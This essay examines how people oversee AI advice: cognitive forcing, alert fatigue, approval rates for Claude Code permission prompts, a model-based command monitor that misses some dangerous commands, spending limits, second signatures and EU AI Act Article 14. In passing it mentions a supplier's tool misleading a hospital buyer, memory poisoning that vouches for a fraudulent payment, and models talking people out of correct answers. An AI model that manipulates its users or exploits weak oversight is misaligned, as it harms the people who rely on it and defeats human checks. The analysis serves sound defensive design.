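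Accuracy over all the questions hardly changed, which suggests that forcing also made people reject some good advice. The averages imply that when the AI's suggestion was right, people found the ingredient about 72% of the time if they saw it immediately and about 67% of the time with forcing. If both effects are real, forcing raises accuracy by 19 points when the AI is wrong and lowers it by 5 when the AI is right. It raises average accuracy only if the AI is right less than about 79% of the time (19/24), assuming people would respond the same way to a better AI. Friction on every summary from a good tool could therefore lower the buyer's average accuracy. The hospital might still want it if following bad advice does much more harm than rejecting good advice.

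People rated the forcing designs as more complex than immediate suggestions (2.95 compared with 2.64 out of 5). The more people liked and trusted a design, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong. Forcing also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than it helped others. Their share of completely correct answers to the questions with wrong advice rose from 2% to 11%. For the others, it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance.

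### Tests since then

Later experiments have had mixed results. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent, and three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites work suggesting that forcing can make automation bias worse.

Making an explanation harder to use doesn't seem to be a good way to add friction. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, 264 people looked for the shortest route through a network and 210 corrected short texts. They saw a suggested answer with a full explanation, a partial one or none. The partial explanation was meant to make people work out the rest. It reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, but the full explanation reduced it more. This fits five earlier studies, also cited in *AI Watchdog*, in which explanations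 reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. A pause before the pump summary should help more if the inspectors' own findings are one click away.

The kind of question also matters, though it is hard to say which kind is best. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plan and draft for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. One group had to name an assumption behind a step in the plan. Another had to say what would happen if the most important step failed or changed. A third answered both questions, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed".

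People who named an assumption accepted flawed work least often, and people who answered the "what if" question accepted it most often. The difference between these two groups was significant (p = 0.008), but neither differed significantly from the people who just clicked "Proceed". A further analysis, adjusted for the task and people's traits, associated the assumptions question with less accurate feedback than no question. These results are therefore rather uncertain. Users thought the "what if" question was more helpful, so a hospital that chose a form of friction by asking staff which they preferred might well choose badly.

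Friction takes time, sometimes more than the AI saves. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) gave 24 people short writing tasks with an ordinary chatbot, with six deliberately awkward versions, and with no AI. Tasks took an average of 3.15 minutes with the ordinary chatbot, 6.56 with a version that required prompts of at least 20 words and replied with about half as many, and 6.11 with one that replied only with questions. All six awkward versions took longer than writing without AI and raised workload and frustration.

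People did feel more ownership of what they had written, and with most versions they remembered more of it. But Chen and Gero did not test whether anyone caught more mistakes. Some people also found ways around the friction. One reached the word minimum by typing strings of repeated letters, and another pasted in the chatbot's earlier answers. A buyer who has to give a reason for renewing could similarly copy a sentence from the summary.

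Deciding first also needs enough time. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) asked 393 people to read conflicting documents and write an essay defending a decision. Some had a language model from the start, some only for the last third of the time, and some not at all. People who began on their own wrote better essays when they had 30 minutes, but people who had the model from the start did better when they had only 10. People's ratings of their own critical thinking barely differed between the groups, so a buyer whose access to the model didn't suit the time available probably wouldn't notice.

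Deciding first is also a problem for the hospital buyer because forming an independent view of the pumps means reading the reports that the summary was supposed to replace. It would be quicker to list beforehand the findings that would rule out a renewal, such as a failed alarm test or a dosing fault, and then look for each one in the summary. This should also help against selective framing, because the buyer would notice if the summary left out a listed finding.

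Cognitive forcing would probably help less against persuasion. The students described earlier who gave up correct answers after talking to a model had already committed to those answers, with 95% confidence on average. According to *AI Watchdog*, nobody seems to have tested it against manipulation in longer conversations.

### What happens by the fiftieth prompt

The main objection to friction is habituation, meaning that people respond less to something the more often they encounter it. Most of the experiments above lasted an hour or less, but a hospital would keep its prompts for years.

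Hospitals have already seen this with software that warns doctors about dangerous prescriptions. In their 2006 review, *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of the alerts. Many of those overrides were reasonable, because the alert did not matter for that patient. But correctly dismissing dozens of useless alerts gets doctors into a habit, known as alert fatigue, that carries over to the alerts that matter.

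People don't ignore every warning. Akhawe and Felt examined more than 25 million browser warnings in *Alice in Warningland* (2013). Chrome users clicked through 70% of warnings about a site's security certificate, while Firefox users clicked through 33%. Users of both browsers clicked through less than a quarter of malware and phishing warnings. People may have ignored certificate warnings more partly because those warnings often appear on harmless sites. The gap between the two browsers suggests that design also matters.

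AI agents have brought the problem back. Claude Code is a tool in which a model writes software and runs commands on the user's computer, and in its manual mode it asks for permission first. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are safe, so this rate doesn't show whether users would refuse a dangerous one. To test that, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session that included one request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

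Anthropic published these figures to argue for replacing the requests with an automatic check. The testers were also not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than most users. Even so, 5% is a very low catch rate for a command chosen to look dangerous, and a misleading summary would be much harder to spot.

Adding a human reviewer after the automatic check would have stopped very few more commands. The check, which is itself a model, blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands and missed 116. The testers caught only six of those.

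### Saving friction for a few decisions

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. The difference suggests that people still read a prompt when it is rare and matters to them, although plans may just contain more to disagree with.

Suppose the buyer has half an hour a day for the purchasing system's prompts. The buyer can spend only nine seconds on each prompt if there are 200, but six minutes if there are five, which is long enough to open an inspection report. The usual answer to habituation is therefore to reserve friction for choices that are rare, costly or hard to reverse.

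This works only if the dangerous choice is among the five. Suppose that one of 200 requests is dangerous, and that the buyer has a 5% chance of catching it in a nine-second review and an 80% chance in a six-minute one. If the system picked five requests at random, the dangerous one would be among them 2.5% of the time, so the buyer would catch it only 2% of the time (0.025 × 0.8), compared with 5% from glancing at everything. To beat that 5%, the selection must include the dangerous request more than 6.25% of the time (0.05/0.8). A sensible selection rule should do this easily, but a rule designed to deceive the buyer would not.

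It therefore matters a great deal who decides when to interrupt the user. If the model triggers requests for attention, none will appear when it is confidently wrong or following a planted instruction. A supplier that wants customers to renew has no reason to interrupt them. Users tend to choose whatever stops the interruptions. Anthropic reports that about half of active users of the command-line version have written their own rules to let some commands run without approval, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission requests switched off.

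The hospital itself is the best candidate, provided it writes the rule in advance and bases it on the action, such as the price, the length of the contract or a change of bank account. A supplier can't alter these facts with a well-written summary. Adding a few random picks would occasionally catch a danger that the rule did not anticipate.

Staff also have to put up with any remaining friction. Giuseppe Riva, a psychologist quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, thinks professionals in fields such as healthcare may accept it, while ordinary users typically abandon systems that require effort.

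### Limits on the action

A decision-side check has most of the reliability of a parameterised query. The purchasing system is a program that receives an order with a supplier, an amount, a bank account and a list of signatures. A developer can specify exactly which orders to refuse, and the system can block them, as a monitor blocks a forbidden action. If every order passes through the system, a £50,000 limit stops every order above that amount, however persuasive the AI's prose is. Anthropic's automatic check, by contrast, has to judge what each command would do, and it missed about one dangerous command in nine.

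A spending limit caps the cost of a bad decision, though it doesn't make one less likely. It needs to cover totals as well as single orders. If buyers can spend up to £10,000 without approval, a supplier's tool could steer one of them into ten orders of £9,000 each. A further limit of £30,000 per supplier per quarter would block the fourth order, when the buyer had spent £27,000.

Confirmation through a separate channel means checking a fact with someone the suspect text has not influenced. In the earlier example, where an agent with altered memory vouched for a fraudulent payment, the finance operator could have phoned the supplier. The operator would have to take the number from the hospital's own records, because an attacker who can plant a false assurance can also plant a false phone number. The pump buyer could ask the inspector whether the alarm passed. This works well for checking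 a single fact, but it won't help with a finding the buyer doesn't know to ask about. It also fails if the inspector relies on the same summarising tool to answer.

Reversible steps limit how long a mistake lasts. Suppose that unsuitable pumps cost the hospital £5,000 a month. The hospital would lose £180,000 over a three-year contract, but only £15,000 if it could cancel after three months and the fault had shown up by then. A pump that fails only on a low battery may not fail in that time. Cancelling the contract also can't undo an overdose, so a trial should start where a failure would do least harm.

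An outcome audit compares decisions with what happened afterwards, and it can expose a bias that isn't visible in any single summary. Suppose that one renewal in ten normally turns out badly, but half do when a supplier's tool has steered the buyer. If the hospital investigates any tool with four or more bad renewals out of ten, it will catch the biased tool about 83% of the time and wrongly flag an unbiased one about 1% of the time. But the audit comes too late for those ten contracts. It would also miss a tool that misleads the buyer only once, about the largest order, and it doesn't cover good contracts that the buyer turned down.

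### Two signers, one briefing

A second signature is perhaps the most familiar decision-side check, and its value depends almost entirely on what the second person reads. Suppose the buyer accepts 60% of misleading summaries. If the finance director reads the same summaries and sees the buyer's signature, the director might accept 90% of the misleading ones the buyer accepted. The buyer may also check less carefully because somebody else will look, and accept 80% instead of 60%.

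| Arrangement | Misleading summaries that end in a renewal |
|---|---|
| Buyer alone | 60% |
| Director reads the same summary | 54% |
| The same, and the buyer checks less | 72% |
| Director reads the inspection reports, and the buyer checks less | 8% |

These numbers are invented, and the last row assumes that a director with the reports would accept only 10% of the bad contracts, but they show how two signatures can be worse than one. The purchasing system can verify that two different people signed and that the second opened the reports, but not that either of them thought about the pumps.

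Forensic scientists keep judgements separate through sequential unmasking, in which examiners analyse the evidence and record what they see before they learn anything that might sway them, such as a colleague's conclusion. *A Forensic Science-Based Model* (2025) recommends an expanded version for psychiatric experts who assess people for the courts. The hospital could borrow the procedure by having the director record a view from the reports before reading the summary and the buyer's recommendation. This is the deciding-first kind of friction again, but the hospital would use it only for the few contracts that need two signatures, so the extra time is easier to justify.

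### Decisions that no rule can check

A rule that blocks orders above £50,000 has no equivalent for wrong diagnoses, because a program would have to know the right diagnosis to block a wrong one. Having more people check may not solve the problem either. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which moderately experienced radiologists gave the correct rating only 24.8% of the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Two such radiologists shown the same mammogram and the same wrong suggestion would both be wrong about 57% of the time if their errors were independent, and probably more often, because the suggestion pulls both of them towards the same answer. When both give that answer, a hospital that watches for disagreements won't see one.

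One remedy is to hide the AI's suggestion from one of the two radiologists and send any disagreement to a third. Another is to limit what doctors can do in response to a diagnosis, rather than control the diagnosis itself. A hospital can require a biopsy before surgery, set a maximum dose, or start with a treatment that doctors can stop. These limits apply to actions that can be clearly defined, so a program or a colleague can block any action that breaks them.

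Harm from doing nothing is harder to prevent. If a radiologist accepts a wrong suggestion that a scan is normal, nobody orders a biopsy or a drug, so there is no action to stop. The same is true of the pump contract if it renews automatically unless the buyer objects. A hospital can turn some omissions into actions, for example by letting contracts lapse unless two people sign, or by having a second radiologist read a random sample of the scans marked normal. It can't do this for everything a doctor might have missed. Many readers of AI text, such as voters or patients at home, have no institution that can stop their decisions before they take effect.

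### What European law asks of the overseer

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act uses both approaches. It requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These overseers must be able to remain aware of automation bias, and to disregard the system's output or stop the system.

When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, Article 14 bars the organisation using it from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for police, migration, border control and asylum work, which are some of the areas where a false match does the most harm.

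None of this applies yet. The rules for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, start on 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026. The rules for AI built into regulated products start on 2 August 2028. The EU postponed both dates this year, partly because the technical standards were late. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the delay only provided more time and that the Act still demands too much of high-risk systems. A tool that summarises pump inspections for a purchasing department is probably not on the high-risk list.

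In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies and found that they rely on people to notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes, which people mostly can't do. Green argues that such policies can also do harm, because they make a faulty system look safe and shift the blame for its errors onto the person who was supposed to catch them.

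The experiments support much of this. Being aware of automation bias is a weak defence against it, which is why *A Forensic Science-Based Model* concludes that experts need structured steps from outside. But "can't" is a little too strong. In the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people followed wrong advice a quarter less often with forcing, and people do reject plans when they have time to read them. The two-person rule is also better than a duty to be aware, because an organisation can refuse to act until both people have confirmed the match. Its weakness is that both people may be shown the same candidate with the same high similarity score.

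Green proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all, show evidence that its form of human oversight works, and submit both to public review. Article 14 requires oversight to be effective but sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. A hospital could hold itself to Green's standard without much effort by slipping a few deliberately misleading summaries into the buyers' work, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands, and cancelling any resulting orders. If the buyers and their second signers caught only one in twenty of these summaries, the hospital would know not to count their signatures as a safeguard.
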